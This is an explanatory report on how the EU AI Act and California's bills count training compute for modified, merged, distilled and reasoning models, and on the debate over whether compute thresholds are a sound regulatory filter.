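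eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports a Cursor vice-president's statement that the base model accounted for about a quarter of Composer 2's total compute. Cursor's modification thus used about three times as much compute as the original training, or nine times the one-third limit. For Composer 2.5, which Cursor built from the same Kimi model and released in May, the newsletter Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026) gives Cursor's share of the total as 85%, which is 5.7 times the original training compute and 17 times the limit.

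Some of this compute may not count. If the original isn't a systemic-risk model, the one-third rule includes only operations that directly contribute to parameter updates, which may exclude the many answers generated during reinforcement learning. But Composer 2 would still pass the one-third threshold if slightly more than a ninth of Cursor's compute counted.

The total could also put Composer 2 in the systemic-risk class. If all of Cursor's compute counts, the model exceeds 10^25 FLOP as long as Kimi K2.5 took more than a quarter of that, or 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Kimi K2.5 has 32 billion active parameters, so it would reach that figure with about 13 trillion training tokens. DeepSeek trained V3, a model of similar design, on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the total may well be above the threshold.

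Cursor could still argue that Composer 2 isn't a general-purpose model, because the company specialised it entirely in coding. The consultation draft listed a model trained only on code as one that might be too narrow, but the final guidelines omit that example. It also fits Composer 2 poorly, since Moonshot had already trained the base model broadly. Cursor would need to show that its own training had removed much of that breadth.

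### When the total passes 10^25 but the modification is small

Suppose a company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and releases the weights. An unrelated firm downloads them and trains the model further with 2 × 10^24 FLOP. The total is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the systemic-risk threshold. However, the modification used less than one third (3 × 10^24 FLOP) of the original training compute.

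Under the guidelines, if the original company had done the further training itself, or had paid the second firm to do it, the training would count as part of the same model and the company would have to notify the Commission. If the second firm acted independently, neither firm seems to be responsible, because the original provider's model never crossed 10^25 FLOP and the modifier doesn't meet the criterion for becoming a provider.

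The consultation draft had a separate rule for original models below 10^25 FLOP. The modifier became the provider of a systemic-risk model if the compute for the original and the modification together exceeded 10^25 FLOP, and if the modifier knew the original's compute or could reasonably be expected to know it. The European Commission explained that otherwise nobody would have assessed the systemic risks, since the original provider had no duty to do so. The final section on modifiers leaves out this rule, and the Commission hasn't publicly explained why.

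The law may still reach the modified model, because cumulative compute includes the training behind existing weights, which puts the model at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. But the model lacks a provider, because the modifier's compute is below the one-third threshold. The Commission could argue that this threshold is only indicative and that creating a model above 10^25 FLOP is itself a significant change in systemic risk. The modifier would point to the Commission's questions and answers, in which it reassures anyone below one third. A court could side with the Commission, but fining a firm that had relied on that reassurance would be harsh.

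Larger modifications cause less difficulty. If the firm adds 4 × 10^24 FLOP instead, the addition exceeds one third of the original model's training compute, and the firm becomes the provider. The total of 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP then puts its model in the systemic-risk class.

The problem gets worse when several firms modify a model in turn. If one firm adds 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP to the same 9 × 10^24 model and releases the result, and a second firm adds 3.9 × 10^24 to that, the total is 1.58 × 10^25. The second firm added less than a third of the compute used to train the model it downloaded (1.19 × 10^25), but more than a third of the compute used to train the first model (9 × 10^24). The guidelines don't specify which of these is the "original model".

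### Merging and starting from existing weights

Model merging combines the parameters of two or more trained models into a single model. The simplest method averages them, so a parameter that is 0.4 in one model and 0.6 in the other becomes 0.5. This takes only an operation or two per parameter, so nearly all the compute behind a merged model comes from training the original models.

The annex requires providers to include "the training compute used to train the combined model weights". It doesn't explain what to do when the merged models share part of their history. Suppose a company trains a base model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, makes two copies, and trains one further on medicine and the other on law, with 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP each. It then merges the two variants:

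- Whole models added together: (6 + 1.5) × 10^24 + (6 + 1.5) × 10^24 = 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP
- Shared base counted once: (6 + 1.5 + 1.5) × 10^24 = 9 × 10^24 FLOP

Erben and colleagues recommend counting the shared base once and adding the compute unique to each variant. This is also the better reading of the annex, because the company trained the base only once. Adding up each model's full compute would include 6 × 10^24 operations that no chip performed.

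Many leading developers also average checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in a single training run, because the average often performs better than the last copy. If a provider averaged ten checkpoints from near the end of a 9 × 10^24 FLOP run, adding up the training compute of each checkpoint would give almost 9 × 10^25 FLOP, which the Commission is very unlikely to have intended.

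Models with no common base share no training operations, so both methods give the same total. That total may overstate what the merged model can do. Erben and colleagues cite research showing that the capabilities of merged models don't grow in proportion to their combined compute, and they warn that strict counting could discourage merging, which is a useful technique.

Their advice changes when developers build a mixture-of-experts model from existing models. If a developer joins ten models trained with 10^25 FLOP each, they recommend using the figure for the largest of the ten rather than the combined 10^26, because they think joining models mostly makes use of abilities the models already have.

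| Combined model | Whole models added together | Advice of Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Two variants of one base | 1.5 × 10^25 | 9 × 10^24 |
| Two unrelated models at 7.5 × 10^24 each | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.5 × 10^25 |
| Ten checkpoints from the end of a 9 × 10^24 run | Almost 9 × 10^25 | 9 × 10^24 |
| Ten 10^25 models joined in a mixture of experts | 10^26 | 10^25 |

In the last case, the recommended figure isn't above the systemic-risk threshold, which requires more than 10^25 FLOP, although any training after the models are joined would put it over. The annex suggests using the higher figure if the ten models have no shared base, because it counts the compute behind all existing weights that go into a model. The advice also gives developers an obvious way to hide compute, by joining one large model with many slightly smaller ones. Erben and colleagues acknowledge this, but they found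 no evidence that developers were doing it and suggest changing the rule if they start.

Companies can also leave the models separate and send each question to the most suitable one. Erben and colleagues wouldn't add up the training compute of the models in such an ensemble, because no model's parameters change.

The one-third rule could also leave a model above the systemic-risk threshold without a provider when an outsider does the merging. Suppose a hobbyist averages two unrelated open models of the same design, each trained with 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The merged model has cumulative training compute of 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold, but the averaging took almost no compute, far less than a third of what either original took. Exempting hobbyists is sensible, but a large company that merged two much bigger models would be exempt for the same reason.

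### Distillation and the parent's training

Under the annex, a provider that merges models must count the compute that produced their weights, but a provider that distills a model by training a student on a parent's outputs can leave out the compute used to train the parent.

Suppose a company has a dense parent model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens. It trains a student with 30 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, two trillion of which the parent wrote and the company keeps private:

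| Work | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Training the student | 6 × 30 billion × 10 trillion | 1.8 × 10^24 |
| Generating the parent's text | 2 × 400 billion × 2 trillion | 1.6 × 10^24 |
| Total under the annex | | 3.4 × 10^24 |
| Training the parent | 6 × 400 billion × 20 trillion | 4.8 × 10^25 |
| Total with the parent's training | | 5.1 × 10^25 |

The student is at a third of the systemic-risk threshold by one count and five times the threshold by the other. The method of distillation also affects the count. Some developers run the parent over the student's entire training text and teach the student to match the probability that the parent gives to each possible next token. In this example, running the parent would take 8 × 10^24 FLOP. If that compute counts, the student's total would be 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the threshold, even without counting the parent's training.

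The guidelines take a broad view of a model's lifecycle, which supports a different reading than the annex does. The Commission took this view partly because techniques such as distillation make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. If the parent's lifecycle includes the student, the company can't treat the student as a separate model at 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP. The student would be a version of the parent, which is already above the threshold, so the systemic-risk duties would cover both.

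There are good arguments for following the annex instead. Its exclusion is specific to distillation, while the passage on lifecycles is general. The exclusion also applies "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model", which suggests that the Commission considered cases where parent and student count as one model. A student that learns from scratch on trillions of tokens has arguably had a large pre-training run of its own, and such a run begins a new lifecycle. The consultation draft explicitly stated that another such run by the same company produced a distinct model.

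The broad reading is stronger if the company makes the student by removing parts of the parent and training what remains, because the student then starts from the parent's weights. The annex would also require the company to include the compute used to produce those weights, though it doesn't specify whether the company must count all of that compute or only a tenth if the student keeps a tenth of the parent's parameters.

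Neither reading makes an outsider responsible for the parent's compute. A firm that pays to use another company's model and trains its own student on the answers isn't acting on that company's behalf, so the two models don't share a lifecycle. If the student counted as a modification of the parent, the firm wouldn't be a provider at all, despite having trained a large language model, because its 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP is less than a third of the parent's 4.8 × 10^25. That would be absurd, so it makes more sense to treat the student as a new model with its own total.

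Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, rank ways of customising a model from careful prompting at the low end, through fine-tuning, to distillation at the high end. They also describe distillation as a way to build new foundation models, so their ranking also leaves open whether a distilled model is a modified model or a new one. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 took the opposite approach from the annex. It covered some models distilled from frontier models, even if their own training compute was far below 10^26 FLOP.

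### A fixed figure and a running total in California

Under California's vetoed Senate Bill 1047, a company that fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would itself have become the developer of a covered model. Below that threshold, the result would have been a derivative, and the original developer would have kept some responsibility for it. At Clark's prices, 3 × 10^25 operations cost about $21 million, so the operation count would have been the harder condition to meet.

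The bill's fixed figure of 3 × 10^25 operations is about 30% of the training compute of an original model just above 10^26 operations, close to the EU's one-third threshold, but only 6% for an original at 5 × 10^26. A modifier can apply a fixed figure without knowing the original's exact compute, which mostly avoids the problem the EU rule has when that compute is unknown. But as models grow, the figure becomes a smaller share of their training compute, so it would cover relatively lighter modifications.

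Senate Bill 53 instead adds the compute of any later material modification to that of the original training run. If an outsider adds 2 × 10^25 operations to a model trained with 9 × 10^25, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the result is a frontier model. In Europe, an equivalent model with a tenth of the compute would fall into the gap.

A running total alone would also cover anyone who fine-tuned a frontier model for an hour. The law seems to prevent this by defining a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold. The outsider in the example used only 2 × 10^25 operations, so unless the original developer's operations are also attributed to the outsider, the law would cover the model but not the company that modified it, much as in the European case.

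### Judging a modified model by its behaviour

The Commission's underlying test concerns how much a modification changes the model, but compute measures how much work went into the modification. The guidelines base the one-third figure on an "expectation" that a modification using that much compute will cause a significant change, and they cite no measurements.

*A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden et al., 2025), a report for the Joint Research Centre, proposes measuring how much a modification changes a model's behaviour. One method compares the capability profiles of the original and modified models, meaning how well each performs across a range of abilities. Another compares their answers to individual questions, which can reveal changes that average scores hide. If the original answers questions 1 to 70 of a 100-question test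 correctly and the modified model answers questions 31 to 100 correctly, both score 70%, but there are 60 questions that only one of them gets right.

Such testing is slow and expensive, so Pacchiardi and colleagues also suggest predicting the change from features of the modification, such as the fine-tuning method and the amount of data and compute. Unlike the one-third rule, their proposal would have researchers first run experiments to find out which features predict a change in behaviour. They set no thresholds because they see the choice as a matter of policy and law, with no objective point at which an altered model becomes a different one.

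Pacchiardi and colleagues also considered borrowing the Act's concept of "substantial modification", which applies to high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring. Whether a change qualifies depends partly on whether the provider foresaw it and whether it alters the system's intended purpose. But general-purpose models have no single intended purpose, and the researchers doubt that anyone will soon be able to predict how far a given amount of fine-tuning could alter a model's behaviour.

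A behavioural test would treat some of the cases above differently. The small model whose maths score rose by 23 percentage points might well count as new, while Tülu after preference tuning, which raised its average score by three points, probably wouldn't. The test could also catch a modification that used very little compute but gave a model dangerous knowledge of biology. But a modifier couldn't apply it before training, and small firms would have to pay for tests to find out whether they had any duties.

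Hacker and Holweg propose combining a compute threshold with "consequence scanning", a structured search for risks that a modification introduces or increases. The original developer would test the base model in general use, and the modifier would test the changed version in its intended setting. If both keep a copy of the base model, they can check whether a harmful answer comes from the original or from the fine-tuning. For example, a model might falsely accuse a law professor of a crime because its fine-tuning data contained reports about similar cases at the same institution. Such fine-tuning could cause serious harm while using a tiny fraction of the compute used to train the original model.

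## Reasoning models and compute spent after pre-training

Until 2024, developers typically used about a hundred times as much compute to pre-train a language model as for everything afterwards. OpenAI's o1 and the reasoning models that followed changed this. Developers use reinforcement learning to train such models to write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that major companies were turning to other methods while AI laws were still largely based on the assumption that bigger pre-training runs are the way to more capable models.

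This shift affects the operation count in three ways that are easy to confuse. Some compute has moved from pre-training to post-training, where developers can still count it. Some has moved to after release, when the model answers questions, and neither the EU threshold nor the US threshold for models includes this compute. Better training methods also produce the same ability with fewer operations, so a correct count is less informative about the model.

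### One step of reinforcement learning

DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, is the best-documented case. DeepSeek built it on the pre-trained version of DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025) describes a cycle that the company repeated thousands of times:

1. The model writes a group of attempts at each question.
2. A checker scores them. For maths, a program compares the final answer with the known one, and for code it runs the code. For open-ended requests, another model does the scoring.
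3. The training program changes the parameters so that the better attempts become more likely and the worse ones less likely.

Suppose the model makes four attempts at a maths problem and gets one right, so the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The program subtracts the mean, 0.25, from each score and divides the result by the standard deviation, 0.43. The right attempt gets about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, and these numbers set the direction and strength of the parameter changes. If all four attempts are right, or all four are wrong, every score equals the mean and the model learns almost nothing from the attempts, though generating them took as much compute.

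Writing an attempt requires only forward passes, at two operations per parameter per token, while training on it takes the usual six. If the developer trains on every attempt, writing accounts for a quarter of the operations. The share rises if the developer discards many attempts, or if the attempts are so long that attention adds many operations. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* puts writing at four operations per active parameter per token because V3's attention requires so many. It adds four for the backward pass and treats the writing as the forward pass.

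| Case | Writing or searching | Training | Share spent on writing or searching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, short attempts, all used | 2 per parameter and token | 6 | 25% |
| Same model, one attempt in ten used | 20 | 6 | 77% |
| DeepSeek-R1, Epoch AI's estimate | 4 | 4 | 50% |
| AlphaGo Zero, per move | 5.4 × 10^13 | 10^11 | 99.8% |

Generating text takes up a larger share of chip time than of operations, because a model produces text one token at a time and the chips spend longer waiting for data. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes 5–20% utilisation for reinforcement learning and 15–35% for pre-training. A provider that estimates compute from chip-hours therefore needs a separate utilisation figure for each stage. Suppose a model used 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP in pre-training, followed by 2 million H100 hours of reinforcement learning.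 At 12.5% utilisation, the middle of Epoch AI's range for reinforcement learning, the total is 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP. If the provider used 25%, the middle of the range for pre-training, it would get 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP and notify the Commission of a model that is actually below the 10^25 threshold.

### AlphaGo Zero and the Commission's rules

In AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's self-taught Go program, the search for moves took 540 times as many operations as training the neural network. But the network trained on moves improved by the search, so its training depended on the search.

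Erben and colleagues would count the search because the positions it produced were much more useful to that network, at that stage of its training, than to a different model. The search would also count under the Commission's guidelines, which include the generation of private synthetic data, even samples that the provider discards. The attempts a language model writes during reinforcement learning fit that description. Attempts that are all correct or all incorrect would therefore count, even though they barely change the model. AlphaGo Zero itself, like a chess program, would be exempt.

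A provider could exclude the attempts from the count by publishing them, but reasoning examples are especially valuable to competitors. Late in R1's development, DeepSeek fine-tuned the base version of V3 on about 800,000 samples, most of them reasoning examples. If each sample had 8,000 tokens, as Epoch AI assumes, two passes over them took about 2.8 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a thousandth of V3's pre-training. Epoch AI notes that this is enough to turn a base model into a competent reasoner, which may explain why companies such as OpenAI keep their models' reasoning secret.

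The guidelines require developers to estimate compute in advance, and reinforcement learning also makes this harder. A developer chooses the number of parameters and pre-training tokens before it starts, but the length of an attempt depends on what the model has learned so far. R1's attempts averaged about 4,000 tokens over the first phase of reinforcement learning and reached about 8,000 by its end. A developer that planned for the shorter length and got the longer one would use at least twice the compute it expected to use on this stage.

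### How much compute went into DeepSeek-R1

Epoch AI estimated the first and main phase of R1's reinforcement learning as follows:

8,000 steps × 1,024 questions × 64 attempts × 4,000 tokens ≈ 2.1 × 10^12 tokens

2.1 × 10^12 tokens × 37 billion active parameters × 8 ≈ 6 × 10^23 FLOP

That is almost a fifth of the 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP that DeepSeek used to pre-train V3, and it fits Erben and colleagues' statement that R1's developers put about 20% of its compute into post-training. But DeepSeek hadn't disclosed the number of questions and attempts per step when Epoch AI made the estimate, so Epoch AI took both from DeepSeek's earlier work. It warned that the result could easily be too high by a factor of two.

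Judging by chip-hours, the 20% figure is likely to be more than three times too high. *DeepSeek R1*, a profile of the model, lists 147,000 H800 hours for all of R1's post-training, including 101,000 for the first phase. Epoch AI puts V3's pre-training at 2.66 million hours, so post-training added only about 5.5% to the chip-hours. Its share of operations was probably smaller still, since chips usually complete fewer operations per hour during reinforcement learning.

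Either way, R1's total stays below 4 × 10^24 FLOP, well under the European threshold. The improvement over V3 was large for so little additional compute. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for high-school students, accuracy rose from 39% to 80%. In programming contests on the website Codeforces, V3 outperformed 59% of human participants and R1 outperformed 96%. On SimpleQA, which tests factual knowledge, the score rose only from 25% to 30%. Reinforcement learning seems to have helped most where a program can check the answers.

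### GPT-5 and the models after it

Until GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, OpenAI used roughly a hundred times as much training compute for each new GPT generation as for the one before. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5 very likely took less compute than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier, yet did better on many tasks such as coding and search. OpenAI hasn't published a training compute figure for either model.

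Epoch AI's explanation is that post-training had become the better investment. It estimates that the new reasoning techniques let a developer cut pre-training about tenfold without losing performance. In its example, a developer spending $2 million on post-training could match the same model with $20 million of pre-training instead of $200 million. Epoch AI bases the tenfold figure on limited data, and the saving varies between benchmarks. OpenAI could in principle have applied the same techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have required more experiments and training data than it had time to prepare while competing with Anthropic and others.

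The comparison covers only the final training run. OpenAI probably spent more on developing GPT-5 overall, since its research spending on compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. The Commission's guidelines also leave out most experiments, so the two models would probably rank in the same order under them. That order could change if OpenAI used a larger model to generate private training data for GPT-5, because the operations used to generate that data would count towards GPT-5's total.

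Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase reasoning training tenfold every four months. At that rate, reasoning training that starts at 1% of pre-training compute would equal pre-training after eight months. Most of a model's training can also happen after the base model is built. Cursor did about three-quarters of the training for Composer 2 after starting from another firm's base model, though some of Cursor's share was further pre-training.

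All of this compute can be counted, so it is a problem only for laws that leave it out. Heim and Koessler's 2024 recommendation to count only pre-training would now miss a growing part of training. It would also reward developers for moving more of their training into the uncounted stage. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has raised the same concern about proposals to limit pre-training alone. The AI Act and California's SB 53 avoid this problem because they include reinforcement learning.

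### Compute used after release

A reasoning model also needs more compute each time someone uses it. A 500-token answer from DeepSeek-V3 takes about 3.7 × 10^13 operations. If R1 writes 8,000 tokens of reasoning first, it takes about 1.2 × 10^15 operations with attention, roughly thirty times as many. Users can increase this further by asking for 64 answers and taking the most common one, a method DeepSeek also used when it tested R1 on AIME. None of these operations changes a parameter, so they add nothing to the model's cumulative training compute. A provider could make its model better at hard problems by letting it reason for four times as long, without moving any closer to the 10^25 threshold.

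It is hard to say how much training compute a developer can replace in this way. In the data from *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), GPT-4.5 did better than OpenAI's reasoning model o3 on pre-training loss, the average error in predicting text, but o3 scored 149 on Anthropic's internal index of abilities and GPT-4.5 scored 137. Kaplan explains that pre-training loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. So o3's lead must come from later training, longer reasoning or both, and the scores don't show how much each contributed. The comparison between V3 and R1 and Epoch AI's tenfold saving have the same limitation. To isolate the effect of longer reasoning, a researcher would have to test one trained model with different limits on reasoning length.

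Companies have more of this compute available than before. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity of the world's AI chips to run agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the chips' total speed in 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. Counting operations per second therefore understates how quickly the use of reasoning models can expand.

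The count also depends on a boundary between training and use that isn't always clear. Suppose a company saves the answers its model gives to customers and later trains the next version on the best of them. The answers have become private synthetic data, which suggests that the operations that generated them should count, but the company would have performed those operations anyway. The guidelines don't address this case. If every answer counted, including the ones the company didn't select, the next version could cross the threshold mainly because the previous one had many users.

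### Better algorithms and effective compute

Even a complete count would be less informative each year, because developers keep finding ways to get more from each operation. Researchers account for these gains with effective compute, the number of operations multiplied by the gain in efficiency since some baseline. If new methods are three times as efficient as last year's, a run of 10^26 operations has an effective compute of 3 × 10^26 by last year's standard, but both laws count it as 10^26.

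The available measurements of this gain vary widely:

- Llama 3 70B took about twice as much compute to train as DeepSeek-V3, which came out eight months later, and performs significantly worse. Epoch AI attributes the difference to better algorithms, particularly V3's architecture. For this pair of models, efficiency more than doubled in under a year.
- The price of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by between 9 and 900 times a year, depending on the level, Epoch AI finds. This is a poor measure of training efficiency, since it also reflects cheaper chips and smaller profit margins.
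- Since the start of 2026, OpenAI's pre-training loss has fallen four to ten times as fast as it did from 2022 to 2025, according to an estimate by the evaluator METR that Radar Digital reports. Measures of what the models can do did not speed up by nearly as much.

METR's estimate is evidence against Caputo's view in early 2025 that progress from pre-training had probably stalled. It also shows why regulators couldn't simply replace raw operations with effective compute. The size of the gain depends on whether they measure text prediction, mathematics or something else. They would also need to know each company's methods, which are trade secrets, and to train models with and without each method to test how much it contributes. Erben and colleagues consider such experiments too expensive for most researchers and ask whether the authorities could fund some.

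One of Erben and colleagues' enforcement proposals is to investigate models that perform unusually well for their declared compute. Efficiency gains also weaken this proposal, because an honest company with better algorithms would look the same as one that underreports its training compute.

### Whether the largest runs still produce the best models

Defenders of compute thresholds have a good reply to much of this. Erben and colleagues observe that companies have tended to respond to better algorithms by training larger models instead of saving the money. A developer that can match last year's best model with a third of the operations will usually keep its budget and build a better one. If every leading developer does this, models trained with a given number of operations will become more capable over time, but those trained with the most operations will still be the most capable. A threshold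 meant only to pick out the leading models would then keep working, as long as regulators adjust it. In September 2025, Epoch AI similarly forecast that GPT-6 would need more compute than GPT-4.5 once OpenAI had learned to use reasoning training at that scale.

The evidence up to 2025 that models trained with more compute are more capable was already mixed. Grok 4 had the largest known training run but no clear lead in ability, and Meta's very large Llama 4 Behemoth didn't clearly beat its rivals either. Most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4, including o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used less than three times GPT-4's compute. GPT-4 used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so these models used less than about 6 × 10^25.

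On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, some of them considerably less, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家. These included models that had advanced the frontier. McCandlish credited much of the recent progress to better algorithms. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that the figure includes reinforcement learning, so Anthropic hadn't simply moved compute from pre-training to a later stage.

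Some of the most capable models of 2026 were therefore trained with less than a fifth of the 5 × 10^26 FLOP that xAI is thought to have used for Grok 4 a year earlier. A regulator who used compute to rank models from different companies by capability would have put them in the wrong order.

The reply may still hold within a single company. Forum member Vladimir Nesov, answering backslashN, points out that "most" allows for Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more than 10^26 FLOP. Nesov's working guess for Fable 5.0 is 3 × 10^26, and he thinks that methods introduced since then could produce an equally good model with about 10^26. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 has the record score, 174, on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. If Nesov is roughly right, Anthropic's best models are also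 its largest, which would fit the reply. Anthropic hasn't published compute totals for the individual models.

Whether compute becomes a better guide again depends on why progress sped up. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index rose almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, with the speedup starting in April 2024, around when reasoning models appeared. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of pseudonymous comments, looked at the companies separately in November 2026 and found that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. It suggests that both companies got the same one-time boost from large-scale reasoning training, at different times. In that case, most of the easy reductions in compute may be over, and further progress would again require larger runs.

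Others attribute Anthropic's acceleration to AI systems that help with its research. McCandlish expects that as AI takes over more of the work on algorithms, capabilities could improve even faster without much larger training runs. The operation count would then become a still less useful measure of ability, even among the leading models.

The choice of threshold already affects which incidents are regulated. McCandlish said that relying on 10^26 FLOP alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face outside regulation, and that Anthropic has recommended 10^25 for large developers since June. OpenAI reported what was apparently the same incident to the EU, where the threshold is 10^25.

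## The dispute over a fixed line

Legal theorists distinguish rules from standards. "Do not drive faster than 100 kilometres an hour" is a rule, and lawyers call it a bright line because it depends on one fact that a camera can record. "Drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard, which a court applies by weighing the weather, the traffic and the state of the road. The rule is easy to enforce, and drivers know in advance how to obey it. But a careful driver doing 105 on an empty road breaks it, while a reckless one doing 90 in fog does not. A court that applies the standard well can get both cases right, but drivers have to guess what the court will later find reasonable.

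Louis Kaplow, a law professor and economist at Harvard, argued in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) that the choice between the two depends largely on how often people will have to apply the law. Lawmakers work out what a rule requires once, when they write it, whereas people have to work out what a standard requires each time they apply it. A regulator could apply a standard to the most advanced AI models one by one, because only about 30 were above 10^25 FLOP in April 2025. But the developers of all the other models also need to know that they are exempt. More than 200 models had passed 10^23 FLOP by the time *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* appeared, and a compute threshold lets most of their developers check whether they are exempt with one multiplication.

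The US order's threshold was close to a pure rule. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, describes crossing 10^26 operations as necessary and sufficient for a general-purpose model to fall under the reporting duty. The order's definition of dual-use foundation models was closer to a standard, but the order used the operation count in place of that definition.

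The AI Act combines a standard, its test of high-impact capabilities, with a rule, the rebuttable presumption at 10^25 FLOP. The rule mainly determines who has to prove what.

Compute could also matter where no threshold exists. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* suggests that a court hearing a negligence case might treat a very large training run as evidence that the developer should have foreseen harm. The court would then weigh the operation count as one fact among many in applying a standard.

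### Compute as a first filter

The fullest defences of the thresholds are in Heim and Koessler's paper and *The Role of Compute Thresholds*. Heim co-wrote both, so they are not independent.

Neither paper treats compute as a good measure of danger. Heim and Koessler describe a chain in which compute correlates with prediction error, error with capabilities, and capabilities with risk, and they accept that every link is imperfect. As a made-up example, if each of the three correlations were 0.8 and each quantity affected only the next one in the chain, the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.5. Three fairly strong links can therefore produce what Heim and Koessler call a "very crude proxy".

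They propose matching the consequences to the quality of the test. A crude proxy should trigger only cheap or provisional duties, such as notifying a regulator and evaluating the model. The evaluation results are a better guide to risk, so they should then determine the expensive duties. Other regulators already work this way. The US Environmental Protection Agency checks whether contaminants exceed a set concentration before it begins a full ecological risk assessment, and the EU's Digital Services Act applies closer scrutiny to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users.

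If a threshold works like this, the developer of a harmless model above it has to do some paperwork and a round of tests. Missing a dangerous model below it is a more serious error, because nobody examines that model. Heim and Koessler rely partly on other laws to deal with such models, and they argue that most AI rules shouldn't depend on compute at all.

The AI Act only partly fits Heim and Koessler's scheme. Classification triggers notification and evaluation, as they recommend, but it also directly triggers duties to reduce risks and secure the model. Heim and Koessler argue that the codes of practice, which spell out how providers can comply, should vary those duties according to test results. They would also let a company relax its security once it had shown that a model was safe enough.

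The largest training runs are said to need the closest scrutiny because they can produce unexpected abilities. Early versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, could barely add or subtract. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds*, the ability appeared at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP and kept improving. Some researchers think such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit for nearly correct answers. The paper replies that all-or-nothing measures are often the ones that matter, such as whether a self-driving car crashes. That is a fair reply, but it supports watching runs larger than any before them rather than setting a threshold at a particular number of FLOP.

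Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* went further, arguing when GPT-4 was current that the leading language models had consistently been the ones trained with the most compute. Anthropic's statement that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP makes that claim much harder to defend. The more modest claim, that an exceptionally large run is worth examining, doesn't depend on the stronger one.

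### Hooker's case against the metric

The best-known critic is the computer scientist Sara Hooker, who headed the research division of the AI company Cohere when she wrote *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argues that the link between compute and risk is uncertain and changing fast, and that no government has given a scientific reason for choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over any other number.

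Much of her evidence concerns small models overtaking large ones. On a public leaderboard of open models, the best score among models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Llama 3 8B easily outperformed Falcon 180B, which has 22 times as many parameters.

Parameters are not compute, however, and the comparison looks different in FLOP. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion:

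- Llama 3 8B: 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP
- Falcon 180B: 6 × 180 billion × 3.5 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP

Falcon took about five times as much compute as Llama 3 8B, not the 22 times that their parameter counts suggest. Hooker also cites BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model that a much smaller one outperformed. BLOOM's developers trained it on only about 366 billion tokens, which took 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly half of Llama 3 8B's total. The examples still support Hooker's point that compute doesn't determine performance, but less strongly than the parameter counts suggest. All these models are also well below 10^25 FLOP, so they don't show whether compute can identify the most capable models.

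Hooker's argument about prediction is stronger. Regulators care about particular abilities, and only some of these, such as writing code, have improved predictably with compute. Researchers often fit their scaling laws to fewer than 100 models, and a threshold meant to last for years depends on projecting these laws far beyond the data. She therefore wants governments to name the risks that concern them, so that scientists can test whether a threshold would catch those risks.

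Some of her other objections are weaker if the threshold is only a first filter. She points out that two models with the same operation count get the same treatment even if only one has had safety training. But a regulator may want to examine both, partly to find out whether the safety training works. Her point about languages is harder to answer. A model that covers many languages needs more compute to reach the same quality in each, so a threshold can burden a developer for serving more people, even if its model is no more dangerous.

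Heim and Koessler wrote that the essay lacked nuance about what compute thresholds are for and didn't accurately represent the laws that use them. Their criticism has some merit, since the US order only required reports. But they don't supply the missing justification for the numbers, and they accept that nobody knows how much risk goes with a given amount of compute. Their best answer is that a filter for the largest runs doesn't need a finding that danger begins at 10^26. Similarly, a speed limit of 100 doesn't depend on a finding that 101 is dangerous. This answer works only if regulators keep raising the number as the largest runs grow.

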